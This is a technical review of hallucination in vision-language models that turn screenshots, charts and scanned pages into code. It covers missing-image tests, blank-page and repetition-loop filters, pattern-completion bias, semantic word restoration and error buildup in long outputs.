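# Hallucination in vision-language models that write code from images

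## Testing with missing images, and filtering blank pages and repetition

Vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text, can turn a screenshot, a chart or a scanned page into code, or into markup such as HTML. This task is called image-to-code. Some of what the models write may be unsupported content, for which neither the picture nor the instructions give any grounds. Their output tends to look equally finished whether or not it depends much on the image. An easy first check is therefore to send the same request with the image removed, or replaced by a blank or different image, and see whether the output changes. This measures grounding, the degree to which the input image determines the output. If the code stays nearly the same, grounding is probably poor.

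The three versions of the check test different things. Removing the image changes the form of the request, and mainly tests whether the system detects that something is missing. A blank image keeps the form the same and has a known correct output, an empty page. Swapping in another picture is the most demanding test for the model, because the output must match the new picture as well as differ from the old result.

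### Requests with no image attached

Most of the evidence on missing images comes from question answering, so applying it to code is an inference. For *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, March 2026), the researchers wrote 200 questions that presuppose a picture and sent them to commercial models with no picture attached. The resulting test set, Phantom-0, has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, satellite views, handwriting, floor plans and circuit diagrams. Each request contained only the question, except that the researchers added "Answer based on the image" where the question would also have made sense without an image.

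GPT-5 then read each answer and marked whether it mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of answers that did neither. It averaged above 60% across the categories for the frontier models in the study, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These models date from 2025, and their successors may have higher or lower rates. Within some model families, the newer version had the higher rate.

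The prompt's wording had a large effect. When the researchers added a routine instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models gave confident answers about nonexistent pictures 90% to 100% of the time. The companies' chat interfaces reported the missing image more often than the programming interfaces did, but this difference disappeared when the prompt stated that there was one attachment. Both findings are a concern for image-to-code, because developers reach the model through a programming interface and a prompt such as "reproduce this screenshot" implies that a screenshot exists.

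Some of the invented material is the kind of content a code generator would put into its output. When asked about a missing circuit schematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro described an audio amplifier with a volume control, built around a chip labelled LM386. For a missing floor plan, it described a church with a labelled nave and vestry. Two Gemini models asked to transcribe the same missing note produced unrelated messages. Disagreement between runs is therefore a useful hint of invention, but agreement is much weaker evidence that the content is real, because a strong prior (what a model is likely to output without the image) can produce the same invention every time.

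The definition of the mirage rate is too broad. GPT-5 checked answers only for an admission that the image was missing or a sign of doubt, so a vague answer that described nothing would still count as a mirage. GPT-5 was also one of the models under test. These problems affect the exact percentages more than the practical danger, which Asadi and colleagues describe well. An upload fails, or one step of a pipeline drops the image, and the model continues without reporting the problem. A sensible safeguard is for the calling program to confirm that the request contains a readable image before it asks for any code.

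A second experiment compared benchmark results with and without pictures. The researchers defined a mirage score:

mirage score = (accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images) × 100%

Four models kept on average 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on six image and video benchmarks when the images were removed. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones near the top. These figures need to be corrected for lucky guesses, which the formula ignores. The VQA-RAD benchmark, for example, consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. Random guessing gets half of them right, so a model that scored 70% with the images would get a mirage score of 71% by guessing without them.

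Luck cannot explain everything, though. The same team fine-tuned a small text-only language model, with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 question-and-answer pairs about chest X-rays, with every X-ray removed. Using only regularities in the text, the model beat the frontier models on held-out questions and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. An image-to-code model trained on pages from a handful of templates is likely to learn a similar shortcut, since the instruction and the first few lines of markup may be enough to identify the template.

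The wording of the prompt also affects the result of the control. Asadi and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 twice without images, once without mentioning this and once with a sentence saying that the image was missing and that the model should take its best guess. Accuracy was lower with the sentence on all three benchmarks. Across the 30 subjects of MMMU-Pro, a college-level benchmark, accuracy was higher without the sentence in 23 and lower in 5. They interpret this as a sign that the model works in two different ways, although they did not examine its internals. A fair control removes the image and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged, because telling the model that the image is missing makes the benchmark look more dependent on vision than it is.

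The study turned the control into a procedure for cleaning benchmarks, called B-Clean. Each candidate model first answers the benchmark without images. The tester then deletes every question that any candidate got right and compares the candidates, with images, on the remaining questions. This removed about three quarters of the questions in each of the three benchmarks tested. MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions, shrank from 1,042 questions to 240. Model rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks.

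After cleaning with B-Clean, GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. Random guessing would be expected to score at least 20%, because the questions have at most five options. The low score is probably a selection effect. B-Clean removes questions that models answered correctly by luck, along with those they answered through real textual shortcuts, and it keeps many questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues treat the cleaned scores only as a comparison among the models used in the cleaning, not as absolute measures. A benchmark for code could use the same method, but its makers would have to choose a threshold, because generated code is rarely completely right or wrong.

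In a deployed system, a controlling program can run the same comparison by requesting the output with and without the image, and treating the result as suspect if the two barely differ. A companion study on heart imaging used a protocol of this kind, together with rephrased questions, and reduced the whole system's mirage rate to zero while maintaining diagnostic accuracy. The check requires at least one more model call per request. When the output is code, similar results may only mean that the page was ordinary, since one login form looks much like another.

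### Looking inside the model

None of this shows what a model does when the image is present, which Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues studied in *Mirage Probes* (June 2026). A single answer doesn't show whether the model used the image, so as a proxy they compared its answers to each question with and without the image. If the two answers were the same and similarly worded, with a similarity above 0.7 between their word counts, they labelled the with-image answer mirage-like. If the model expressed uncertainty about the missing image or said the question was unanswerable without it, they labelled the with-image answer not mirage-like. They set ambiguous cases aside.

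Next, GPT-4o-mini reworded each question four times without changing its meaning. Sometimes rewording alone changed the label of the same model's answer. In those cases, the researchers kept one answer with each label, forming matched pairs that share an image and nearly all of their wording. They used these pairs to train probes, small classifiers that predict the label from a model's internal activations.

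The simplest probe, a linear one reading the model's main internal stream, reached 72.2% accuracy on Ovis2.5-2B and 61.2% on Qwen3-32B-VL. These figures combine three benchmarks, and guessing would score 50%. A classifier given only the words of the answers reached 64.9% and 52.2%. So the activations contain information beyond the wording, but the probe's advantage is only 7 to 9 points overall, and little more than one point for Ovis on one benchmark.

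Another probe did far better, at 91.8% and 77.4%. Its input was the difference between the activations with and without the image. At least part of its success probably comes from the labelling rule, which counted an answer as mirage-like if the two runs came out alike. Such runs tend to have similar activations.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suspect that the label covers two different failures. In one, the model ignores the picture and answers from the text. In the other, it forms a false picture internally and answers from that. Their best evidence comes from the radiology questions, whose wording made Ovis slightly less confident of the correct answer than the bare prompt "What is the answer?" did. Mirage-like answers were still common on those questions, even though the text alone did not help. On MMMU-Pro, however, the questions' wording raised the model's confidence considerably. If they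 are right, removing textual clues from data will prevent only the first failure. They call their account a hypothesis and their results correlational, since they did not alter the activations to see whether the behaviour changed.

The probes are of limited use for an image-to-code product because they need access to a model's weights, and the study covered only question answering with two models. The researchers dropped a third model, from the GLM family, because so few of its answers mentioned that the picture was missing. The labelling procedure is easier to adapt, since running a request twice and comparing the visible text of the two results requires no access to the model's internals.

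### Shuffled images and text-only scores

Comparing finished outputs is an imprecise way to test whether a model uses its images when the model gives different code on every run. A more precise test uses the loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts a known correct program. The tester computes the loss with the right images, then shuffles the images among the examples and computes it again. If the model ignores its images, the loss will not rise.

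*Agentic World Action Models* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test from robotics. Part of the system, AW-0, takes camera views of a workspace and an instruction such as "Clean keyboard with a cloth", and writes a short program of robot skills. On held-out demonstrations, the loss on the code was 0.535. It rose by 1.774 with mismatched images, which shows that the program depends heavily on the image. If the loss is in natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that the model gave to a correct token (a word or fragment of code) fell from about 59% to about 10%.

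Liu and colleagues' model, AW-0, clearly uses its camera images but often names the wrong thing. When it wrote programs freely, 87.5% of them parsed as valid code, but their F1 scores against the reference programs were only 0.534 for quoted names, which are mostly the objects to handle, and 0.365 for the basic robot commands. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect match scores 1. The loss came from an easier task, in which the model sees correct surrounding code while it predicts each missing piece.

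The shuffle has two more weaknesses. First, images drawn at random from other tasks look very different from the right ones, so a model could react strongly to a kitchen in place of a desk without reading any small detail in either. For screenshots, a harder test would swap two versions of the same page that differ in one price or one menu item. Second, a wrong image both removes the right information and adds false information that conflicts with the instruction, and some of the 1.774 may reflect that conflict. Repeating the test with blank images would separate the two effects.

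A text-only control can give a similar measurement for an image-to-code benchmark. The model receives the instruction and any text the benchmark normally attaches, but no picture, and the benchmark scores its code as usual. Suppose a chart benchmark gives 70 points with the picture and 40 without. Then a plausible generic chart earns 40 points, and only 30 depend on the chart in the picture. Asadi and colleagues recommend reporting this kind of difference rather than the raw score. They also found that, without images, Gemini 3 Pro did better when the prompt named the benchmark, so a clean control leaves the name out.

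A low text-only score suggests that a benchmark requires the image, but a model can still invent details in any one output. It may need the screenshot for the layout, the colours and most of the text, and still make up the telephone number in the footer. Tests that remove or replace the whole picture won't detect that error. Tests with scrambled text come closer, because a model cannot guess the next word of a sentence that makes no sense. *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text recognition, cites such a test of the document parser MonkeyOCRv2. Its accuracy on scrambled text at low resolution rose from 55.4% to 72.1% after its developers added a pretraining task of reconstructing pixels. Reading from the page and guessing from context therefore seem to be separable skills, and training can change how much a model relies on each.

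### Blank pages and repetition loops in documents

Systems that convert documents to markup routinely encounter inputs like those in the blank-image test, because scanned books contain empty pages and faded print. When the visual evidence is weak, the model may rely on learned patterns instead, for reasons discussed in the next section. It may then write fluent text that is not on the page, or repeat the same phrase, table row or rising series of numbers in a loop.

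An early way to stop repetition was to detect it during generation. Nougat, a 2023 model from Meta that turns pages of scientific papers into markup, gives a score to each token it picks. These scores vary in normal text but flatten out when the model gets stuck in a loop, so Nougat's developers stopped generation when the variation dropped and stayed low. This method suits loops, but invented text that reads like ordinary prose may not cause such a drop.

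Karmanov, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) observed in *ÉCLAIR* that models trained only on academic papers, such as Nougat, often fail on visually varied pages. These models invent text, loop, or stop too early and omit part of the page. After initial training on 5 million pages from scientific papers, ÉCLAIR, a parser from NVIDIA, had a word error rate of 26.4% on 789 varied test pages. Fine-tuning on a wider range of documents cut the rate to 15.1%, and adding a repetition penalty, which lowers the score of tokens the model has already written, reduced it to 14.2%.

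The penalty thus helps only a little compared with the data, and it can harm markup. A long table correctly repeats the same cell tags hundreds of times, and a strong penalty would make the model less likely to produce them. Karmanov and colleagues used a mild setting of 1.1.

ÉCLAIR's output can also be checked for syntax. With full output switched on, the model writes each block of text in a fixed pattern: the coordinates of the top-left corner, the text, the coordinates of the bottom-right corner, and a label for the kind of block. A short program can verify that every block follows this pattern. It catches a loop that reaches the length limit inside a block, because that block is left unfinished. It doesn't catch a loop that repeats complete blocks unless it also looks for duplicate coordinates, and it can't detect an invented sentence inside a well-formed block.

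*ParseFixer* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a set of rules to the output of an existing parser, MinerU2.5 Pro, to find failed pages. A page counts as failed if its output is empty or extremely short, heavily repetitive, or garbled. ParseFixer sends the image of each failed page to a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which transcribes the page again from the image. The prompt tells the model to treat the image as the only source of truth and to repeat text only where the page does. If a rule-based check finds that the new version contains explanations, loses content or adds a lot of foreign text, the system keeps the old version.

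Yu and colleagues warn that simply deleting duplicates with a program, instead of transcribing the page again, also deletes repetition that belongs to the original. For example, a form with twenty identical lines would lose nineteen of them.

The repairs were tested on 1,005 page images from a public competition, where the system came third. Repairing loops and garbled text lowered the text edit distance (the share of characters that differ from the reference; lower is better) from 0.156 to 0.131. Repairing empty and very short pages lowered it further, to 0.103. These figures come from successive competition entries, each built on an earlier one, so they do not cleanly isolate the effect of each repair. Still, empty and truncated output seems to have increased the error on this set at least as much as repetition did.

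Symptom rules handle blank pages poorly. An empty output is correct for a blank page but a failure for a page with text. ParseFixer's rules treat both cases as suspicious, which gives a second model the chance to invent text for a blank page. The prompt tells that model to output nothing for an image without readable content, but the model may not comply. It is worse if the first parser invents a tidy paragraph for a blank page, because the output then shows no symptom and the paragraph stays.

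### Detectors that look at the page as well as the text

The solution is to check the image for anything to read. The AI company Reflection did this when it prepared PDF documents as training data for its Beam model. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the filters in unusual detail. A recognition model first transcribes each page, then separate detectors look for repetition loops and blank pages.

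The engineers note that the model can write text for an empty page, so the blank-page filter ignores the transcript and examines the page image with three fast methods from classical computer vision. The first measures contrast. The second finds regions that stay stable as the brightness threshold changes, as printed letters do. The third separates ink from paper with a threshold that adapts to each part of the page. Together they search for connected marks that resemble printed characters. The filter removes any page with too few of these marks, whether it is blank or badly faded.

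The repetition detector works on the transcript, and combines several measurements:

- how far the end of the text compresses, since repeated text compresses very well;
- the longest repeated stretch once the program has masked the digits, so that "Item 1, Item 2, Item 3" counts as repetition;
- the longest runs of identical lines, words or table cells;
- the share of rows that are duplicates, and the share of the text that its most common two-word and four-word phrases take up.

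Optional rules catch runaway counting. A logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, combines the measurements, with separate versions for different kinds of page content. These separate versions address the concern about deduplication, since repetition that would suggest a problem in a paragraph may be normal in a table.

True loops are rare, so a random sample would have contained too few to test on. The engineers sampled risky pages more heavily, then reweighted the results to match the whole collection. The upper part of the table below gives the published rates, and the lower part gives counts derived by applying those rates to 100,000 pages.

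| | Repetition detector | Blank-page filter |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of flagged pages that are faulty) | 89.5% | 98.2% |
| Recall (share of faulty pages that it flags) | 92.0% | 96.5% |
| Recall on severe cases | 99.3% | no figure |
| False-positive rate (share of clean pages that it flags) | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| *Derived, per 100,000 pages:* | | |
| Faulty pages present | about 550 | about 3,300 |
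| Faulty pages flagged | about 510 | about 3,170 |
| Faulty pages missed | about 45 | about 115 |
| Clean pages flagged by mistake | about 60 | about 60 |

*Beam Model Technical Report* does not give the number of faulty pages, but their share can be estimated from the precision P, recall R and false-positive rate f. The odds that a page is faulty are f × P ÷ (R × (1 − P)). If every page without the fault counts as clean, roughly 0.55% of pages have loops and 3.3% are blank or unreadable. Both estimates are uncertain by about a tenth because the false-positive rate is rounded to 0.06%.

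Few of the 45 or so loops that the detector misses should be severe, given the 99.3% in that column. The false-positive rate is small, but it matters more when loops are rarer. In a collection with a tenth as many loops, the detector would still flag about 60 clean pages in 100,000 but would find only about 50 true loops, so its precision would drop from 89.5% to less than half. Anyone who adopts such a filter should measure its precision again on their own pages.

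How to handle a flagged page depends on the purpose. Reflection removes the page and joins up the rest of the document. It drops the whole document if more than 10% of the pages contain repetition, though blank pages do not count towards that limit. It also drops documents whose average confidence score, as reported by the recognition model, is below 0.8. One invented page barely changes the average for a long document, so the confidence filter catches transcripts that are poor throughout. These rules are reasonable for training data, where losing 60 pages in 100,000 makes almost no difference. In an archive or a legal file, each lost page would be an omission, so it is better to use the detectors to find suspect pages and then transcribe those again, with a rollback like ParseFixer's.

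### A training bug that benchmarks missed

Filters correct the output of a model that has already learned to write text for blank pages. In at least one case, the cause was a bug in the data loader. According to Li and colleagues, the developers of olmOCR 2, a 7-billion-parameter document model from October 2025, found that the bug had kept blank pages out of the training set, so the model invented text when given one. They fixed the bug and retrained the model, and its benchmark scores did not change.

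The unchanged scores are the more worrying finding. olmOCR 2's training included automatic tests for abnormal repetition and for text that should be absent, but the model still had the fault. A benchmark made up only of pages full of text can't detect text invented on a blank page, and adding a few blank pages among thousands would barely change the score. Beam's figures imply that about 3 in 100 pages of a large PDF collection are blank or too faded to read. A test set for document conversion should therefore include such pages, score them separately, and accept only an empty output as correct for the blank ones.

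## Why models write things the picture does not show

Mirage behaviour, in which a model answers as if it had seen an image that nobody supplied, explains invented output when the image never arrives, but not when the model has a sharp screenshot and still writes something else. Four causes have some evidence, though the evidence for code is uneven. The first is pattern-completion bias, the tendency to continue a repeated pattern where the picture shows an exception. Researchers have tested it directly on web code. The second is long output, where the evidence comes from captions and from chart data written in a structured format, which is close to code. The third is that models read words by their meaning, and the evidence for this comes from transcription and question answering. The fourth is training pairs whose code contains things the screenshot hides. Dataset builders take this cause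 seriously, but for code the case rests on how the pairs are made more than on a measured effect.

### One odd item in a repeated group

Nguyen, Chaparro and Mastropaolo (2026), in *Pattern over Pixels*, isolated pattern-completion bias with a fill-in-the-blank task. From the 484 real web pages in Design2Code, an established screenshot-to-code benchmark, they kept 30 with clear repeated structures, such as a stack of equal cards or a row of menu items. On each page they chose one group of cards and one group of text items, and resized only one member of the group at a time. They changed a card's width or a text item's font size to 80%, 90%, 110% or 120% of the original. The altered item came first, in the middle or last in its group, which gave 24 variants per page. They rendered each variant with and without visual clutter, for a total of 1,440 screenshots per model.

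The model received the screenshot and the matching HTML, with a blank in place of the altered value. It had to give the missing percentage as a multiple of ten. The sibling elements' values were still visible in the HTML and suggested 100%, but the screenshot showed a different value.

Each answer counts towards one of three measures. Accuracy is the share of answers that give the true value. The bias rate is the share that give 100%, the value the siblings have. "Other error" is the share that give any other value. An answer of 90% for a card at 80%, for example, departs from the pattern but gets the size wrong. The table gives accuracy and bias for the clean screenshots, 360 per model for each type of change.

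| | Card width: accuracy | Card width: bias | Font size: accuracy | Font size: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 68.61% | 26.39% | 13.89% | 70.56% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 8.33% | 69.44% | 10.28% | 66.94% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.44% | 81.94% | 0.83% | 96.11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.06% | 83.33% | 8.89% | 79.44% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.39% | 87.78% | 5.56% | 88.06% |
| **Mean** | **21.17%** | **69.78%** | **7.89%** | **80.22%** |

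Mean bias was higher on text than on cards, which Nguyen and colleagues treat as their clearest evidence that models fall back on the pattern when a difference is hard to see. But most of the increase comes from GPT-5.3-Codex, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. Without that model, the means are 80.6% for cards and 82.6% for text, and two of the remaining four models had slightly less bias on text.

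Better evidence comes from varying the size of the change within each type:

| Size of the altered item | 80% | 90% | 110% | 120% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean bias, card width | 50.7% | 69.3% | 82.2% | 76.9% |
| Mean bias, font size | 69.8% | 88.2% | 87.4% | 75.6% |

A change of 20 points produced less bias than a change of 10, for both types and in both directions. Bias was far greater for widened cards than for narrowed ones. The researchers suggest that enlargement is harder to see. Another possible explanation is that a width above 100% makes a card stick out of its container, so such values are rare in real style sheets and a model is biased toward more common ones. Font sizes above 100% are common, and the asymmetry between enlarging and shrinking is much smaller for text. The bias therefore seems to depend on how rare a value is in code as well as on how visible the difference is.

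Position had a moderate effect. Mean bias on cards was 61.67% when the altered card was in the middle, with a normal card on each side for comparison, and 73.83% when it came first or last. Clutter, which consisted of eight opaque rectangles at random positions covering less than 2% of the picture, had a smaller effect. It raised mean bias by 4.11 points for cards and 1.84 for text, though ChatGPT-5.3's bias on cards fell slightly. Each model answered each screenshot only once, so some of these smaller differences may be due to chance.

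### Reasoning length and written explanations

Counts of hidden reasoning tokens are available for the two OpenAI models. ChatGPT-5.3 used none for 806 of its 1,440 answers, and gave 100% as the answer in 93.2% of those cases. At around 64 tokens, bias fell to 40.8% and accuracy was 21.3%, with almost no further change at around 149 tokens. For GPT-5.3-Codex, bias similarly fell from 78.1% at about 97 tokens to roughly 40% at 200, then changed little up to about 600.

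These figures do not show that longer reasoning would remove half the bias. The models set the length themselves, and a model may reason for longer because something in the image already conflicts with the code. The figures also combine results for cards and text, and for clean and cluttered screenshots. If the easier cases tend to trigger more reasoning, the curve would look the same even if reasoning had no effect. An experiment that fixed the length of reasoning in advance would settle whether longer reasoning reduces the bias.

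The other three models sometimes gave reasons in plain text. Nguyen and colleagues collected all 237 explanations that accompanied an answer of 100%, and had GPT-5.4-mini sort them into three kinds:

- 26.2% cited only the code, for example that the other cards use 100%;
- 59.1% referred to the picture but described the altered item as matching its neighbours;
- 14.8% mentioned the difference and gave 100% anyway.

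The sorting seems reliable, since it agreed with the researchers' own labels on 29 of 30 explanations. In one example of the third kind, Claude Sonnet 4.6 estimated the width of a card at about 118%, noted that this rounds to 120%, which was correct, and then chose 100% as "most consistent with the pattern".

The proportions of the three kinds are much less certain than their existence. Sonnet wrote 192 of the 237 explanations. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 22, of which 10 mentioned the difference and overrode it, while 1 of Gemini 3 Flash's 23 did. Weighting the models equally would put the share of overrides at about 21%. The explanations are a small, self-selected sample. By the published bias rates, these three models gave the answer 100% about 3,800 times, so only about 6% of those answers came with a reason.

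The largest group is also hard to explain. When a model wrongly writes that a card matches its neighbours, the image encoder may have lost the difference, or the language model may have received it and discounted it. We can't tell which happened from the text alone, and the text may not describe the process that produced the answer.

### Weak evidence against a strong expectation

Some of this behaviour would be reasonable in a careful reader. Suppose that one repeated item in twenty differs from its siblings, so the prior probability of an exception is 5%. Suppose also that the visual evidence is ten times as likely if the item is different as it is if the item is the same. Bayes' rule then gives:

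prior odds = 0.05 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.053

posterior odds = 0.053 × 10 ≈ 0.53

posterior probability = 0.53 ÷ 1.53 ≈ 34%

The best single answer is still "the same as the others", even though the picture favours an exception by 10 to 1. The best answer changes only when the evidence favours an exception by more than 19 to 1. At 50 to 1, the probability of an exception is about 72%. These numbers are only an illustration, and a model does not necessarily do anything like this calculation. But the calculation fits the finding that larger changes produce less bias, because larger changes supply stronger evidence.

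It also suggests two remedies. A developer can strengthen the evidence, for instance by sending an enlarged crop of each group, or raise the prior by stating in the prompt that some items may differ from their siblings. Raising the prior may also lead the model to invent exceptions on ordinary pages. The benchmark can't measure this effect because every screenshot in it contains an exception, so a model that never answered 100% would have a bias rate of zero.

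The calculation doesn't fit the overrides well, because an estimate of 118% is strong evidence against 100% unless it is very noisy. The overrides look more like the result of a fixed rule that siblings share a value.

It is hard to judge how far the results apply to ordinary image-to-code, because the test differs from it in ways that have opposing effects. The test prompt shows the siblings' values, whereas a model writing a whole page starts without them, so the pattern should influence it less, at least for the first few items. However, real markup usually gives all the cards in a group one shared class, so an exception needs an extra style rule and the uniform version is easiest to write. The test also allows only multiples of ten, which makes the task easier, since a rough estimate of 118% rounds to the correct 120%.

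Each model had one attempt and, unlike many coding agents, could not render its answer and compare it with the screenshot. All the pages came from one dataset, and the changes covered only width and font size, not colour, spacing or missing elements. The models dated from late March 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The percentages therefore apply only to this task. The direction of the error is better established, because four of the five models gave the siblings' value more often than any other answer for both types of change, and the fifth did so for font size.

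### Reading words by meaning

Expectation can also override visual evidence within a single word. In *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (2025), Shu, Lin and colleagues edited a sign from "MOTEL" to "MMOTEL", and models still read it as "MOTEL". The paper also introduces TextHalu-Bench, a set of 1,740 questions about text in photographs, chosen to include isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare strings. GPT-4o reached an F1 score of 45.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 43.2, while people reached 96.8, according to the preprint. The set also favours text that is partly hidden, faint or in unusual fonts, so the low scores reflect poor visibility as well as a bias towards real words.

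Shu and colleagues looked for a mechanism by comparing the layers of two open models. At each layer, they measured how strongly the activations favoured the wrong token over the right one, and how much of the attention among parts of the image went to regions containing text. Layers with less attention on the text favoured the wrong token more. This is a correlation, but they also intervened by blending a little of the activations from the layer with the most attention on the text into the final layer. The preprint reports that this raised the score of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL from 48.3 to 53.8, but LLaVA-NeXT's only from 27.9 to 28.5. Misdirected attention is therefore probably part of the cause, though most of the errors remained.

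In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) altered about 5% of the characters on 1,455 pages in English, Chinese and Korean, then asked 15 systems to transcribe the pages. They printed the text sharply so that poor visibility would not explain the errors. One kind of alteration scrambled the inner letters of a word, so that "standard" became "sdanartd". Of the scrambled English words that each system got wrong, the share it had restored to the original word was 0% for two conventional text-recognition programs and for Gemini 3 Flash, 24.0% for GPT-5.4-mini, and 58.6% for the document model olmOCR 2.

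These percentages are shares of the errors, not of all altered words. olmOCR 2 got 4.8% of the scrambled words wrong, so it restored about 3 in every 100 of them. That rate is low, but a restored word looks correct, so a proofreader without the page would have no reason to question it.

Gemini 3 Flash was the best of the VLMs here but the worst in the font-size test, where it gave the siblings' value 96.11% of the time. The tasks differ too much for a firm conclusion, but a model that copies letters faithfully evidently won't always copy sizes faithfully, so developers need to test the two separately.

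In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues highlighted one word per page and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read it. The model restored the original word in 4.9% of cases when its letters were scrambled and 6.0% when similar-looking letters replaced the right ones. It never did so when the letters were random, presumably because nothing was left to restore. All 20 restored scrambled words had seven letters or fewer, though 20 words from one small model are weak evidence for an exact length limit. For 19 of the 20, the final-layer activations were among the quarter that had changed least from those for the correctly spelled word. At some layers, attention to a scrambled word was about twice as high as to a normal one, so extra attention to a word does not by itself prevent the error. This complicates the account in *When Semantics Mislead Vision*.

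The altered words also affected how the models read the rest of the page. Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on unaltered words rose from 0.40% on clean pages to 2.93% on pages with scrambled words, while Gemini 3 Flash's rose only from 0.35% to 0.41%. The cause is unclear. A possible clue is that most of the completely wrong answers in the single-word experiment were other prominent words from the same page.

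The amount of visual detail also matters. DeepSeek-OCR is a document model that compresses a page into a small number of image tokens, which its settings can raise or lower. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared the model's precision on ordinary text and on random strings of letters. At the most compressed of the three settings tested, precision was 88.0% on ordinary text and 19.8% on random strings. At the least compressed, it was 97.9% on ordinary text and 61.7% on random strings. PaddleOCR-v5, a conventional pipeline, reached 89.5% on the random strings, so the letters were legible.

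Guessing explains only part of the drop. Random strings are also harder to write because a language model has to assemble them from many uncommon tokens. But the difference between the settings suggests that a model relies more on its language prior when it has less of the image to work with. Reducing the resolution of screenshots with small print to save money is therefore likely to increase this kind of error.

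Models show the same tendency on real documents. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, describes models that corrected some original spelling mistakes and left others alone. This inconsistency makes the changes hard to undo. The conventional OCR program docTR kept the misspellings but introduced recognition errors of its own.

None of these experiments involved writing code, and Lee and colleagues name code as a domain where the behaviour may differ. If it carries over, the errors would probably affect short strings that resemble ordinary words, such as deliberately misspelled product names, abbreviations and variable names in a photographed listing. A test could follow the design of *Reading or Guessing?* (2026), which studied printed editions of Ancient Greek. It used one version of each text with correctly spelled words in scrambled order, and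 another with the words in place but their letters scrambled. In screenshots, scrambling the word order would show whether a model expects "Home, About, Contact" in that order, and scrambling the letters would show whether it repairs a misspelled label.

### Errors that accumulate in long outputs

A VLM writes one token at a time. It chooses token number t from a probability that depends on the image, the prompt and everything it has already written:

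p(token t | image, prompt, tokens 1 to t − 1)

As the model writes code, its text grows while the image stays the same. The image may lose influence relative to the text, and any mistake becomes part of the input for everything that follows, which can cause further mistakes.

The evidence closest to code comes from *Losing Sight of the Image in Long Chart Extraction* (Goel, Das and Takahashi, 2026), which asked five models to list every point of a chart in YAML, a structured text format. A dense scatter plot requires hundreds of coordinates, and a program can check each one against the chart. On real scatter plots from biomedical papers, every model had lower element precision (the share of the points it listed that match the chart) in the last quarter of its output than in the first. It fell from 61.4% to 49.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 50.3% to 27.9% for Qwen3.8 Flash.

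The researchers tested two other possible explanations for the decline. One was that annotators had marked only some of the points in the dense plots, so a correct answer could count as wrong where the marks were sparse. The researchers estimated this effect at about 4 points for most models. Precision still fell by 4.9 to 9.5 points on synthetic charts for which every point was recorded.

Second, the models write from left to right, so the late points come from the right side of the chart, which might simply be harder to read. GPT-5.6 Luna was able to follow an instruction to work from right to left, which made a direct comparison possible:

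| Precision of GPT-5.6 Luna | Left side of chart | Right side of chart |
|---|---|---|
| Writing left to right | 60.9% | 48.5% |
| Writing right to left | 58.2% | 51.7% |

Each side scored about 3 points lower when the model wrote it last. The left side scored higher in both orders, by 9 points on average, because of the chart and its annotation. Order therefore explains only about a quarter of the original gap for this model. The other models did not follow the instruction reliably, so Goel and colleagues mirrored synthetic charts to move the same data points from the end of the output to the beginning. On charts with a single data series, precision was between 5.8 and 23.9 percentage points lower for data points written late, and the effect appeared in all five models.

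In some long outputs, the errors were worse than drift. The models placed points in empty parts of the chart by copying an earlier data series, filling in a regular grid, or continuing with evenly spaced numbers. The YAML was still valid. A detector for repetition loops may miss these grids and number series because they need not repeat any text exactly. The failures were more common when the prompt required a minimum number of points, even though that number was correct. Requiring a fixed number of page elements might have the same effect on code.

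Dividing the chart into tiles raised recall from 48% to 67%, but precision still declined within each tile's output. A developer who splits a long page into regions can expect fewer omissions, but the output for each region may still contain errors. Fine-tuning did not solve the problem either. A version of Gemma 4 fine-tuned on 22,285 charts was about as precise as GPT-5.6 Luna over the first 50 points, but 16.7 percentage points less precise over points 100 to 199. The two models ran with different prompts and output limits, which may account for some of the difference.

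These results show that position in the output matters, but a late error could come from either the fading influence of the image or earlier errors. In *Seeing Far and Clearly*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call errors that follow from earlier ones snowball hallucinations. In their example, a caption mentions a bridge that isn't in the picture and then describes its handrails. They also found that attention to the image declines as the text gets longer. One reason they give is that the way many language models encode position weakens the link between tokens that are far apart. The image normally comes at the start of the input, so each new word is further from it than the last. The second reason they give is that tokens with little information, such as punctuation and patches of background, receive a disproportionate share of the attention.

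Their evidence comes from captions and video descriptions by models such as LLaVA-1.5, which is old by now. Code may create more opportunities for snowballing than captions do, because its parts have to agree with each other. If a model adds a "Pricing" link to a menu by mistake, the page then needs a pricing section for the link to lead to, and style rules for that section. A tester could measure this directly by giving a model the first half of a correct program, with and without one invented element, and comparing what it writes next.

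In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) question whether length is the real cause of these hallucinations. They studied captions that three older models wrote for 500 photographs. In one test they cropped each photograph to about a third of its area, and in another they put two sentences of description into the prompt and asked for further details. Both changes made invented objects appear earlier in the response. The researchers conclude that a model starts to invent objects when it runs out of things it can recognise but the request still calls for more. They measured position as a fraction of the response, so changes in response length may account for some of the shift.

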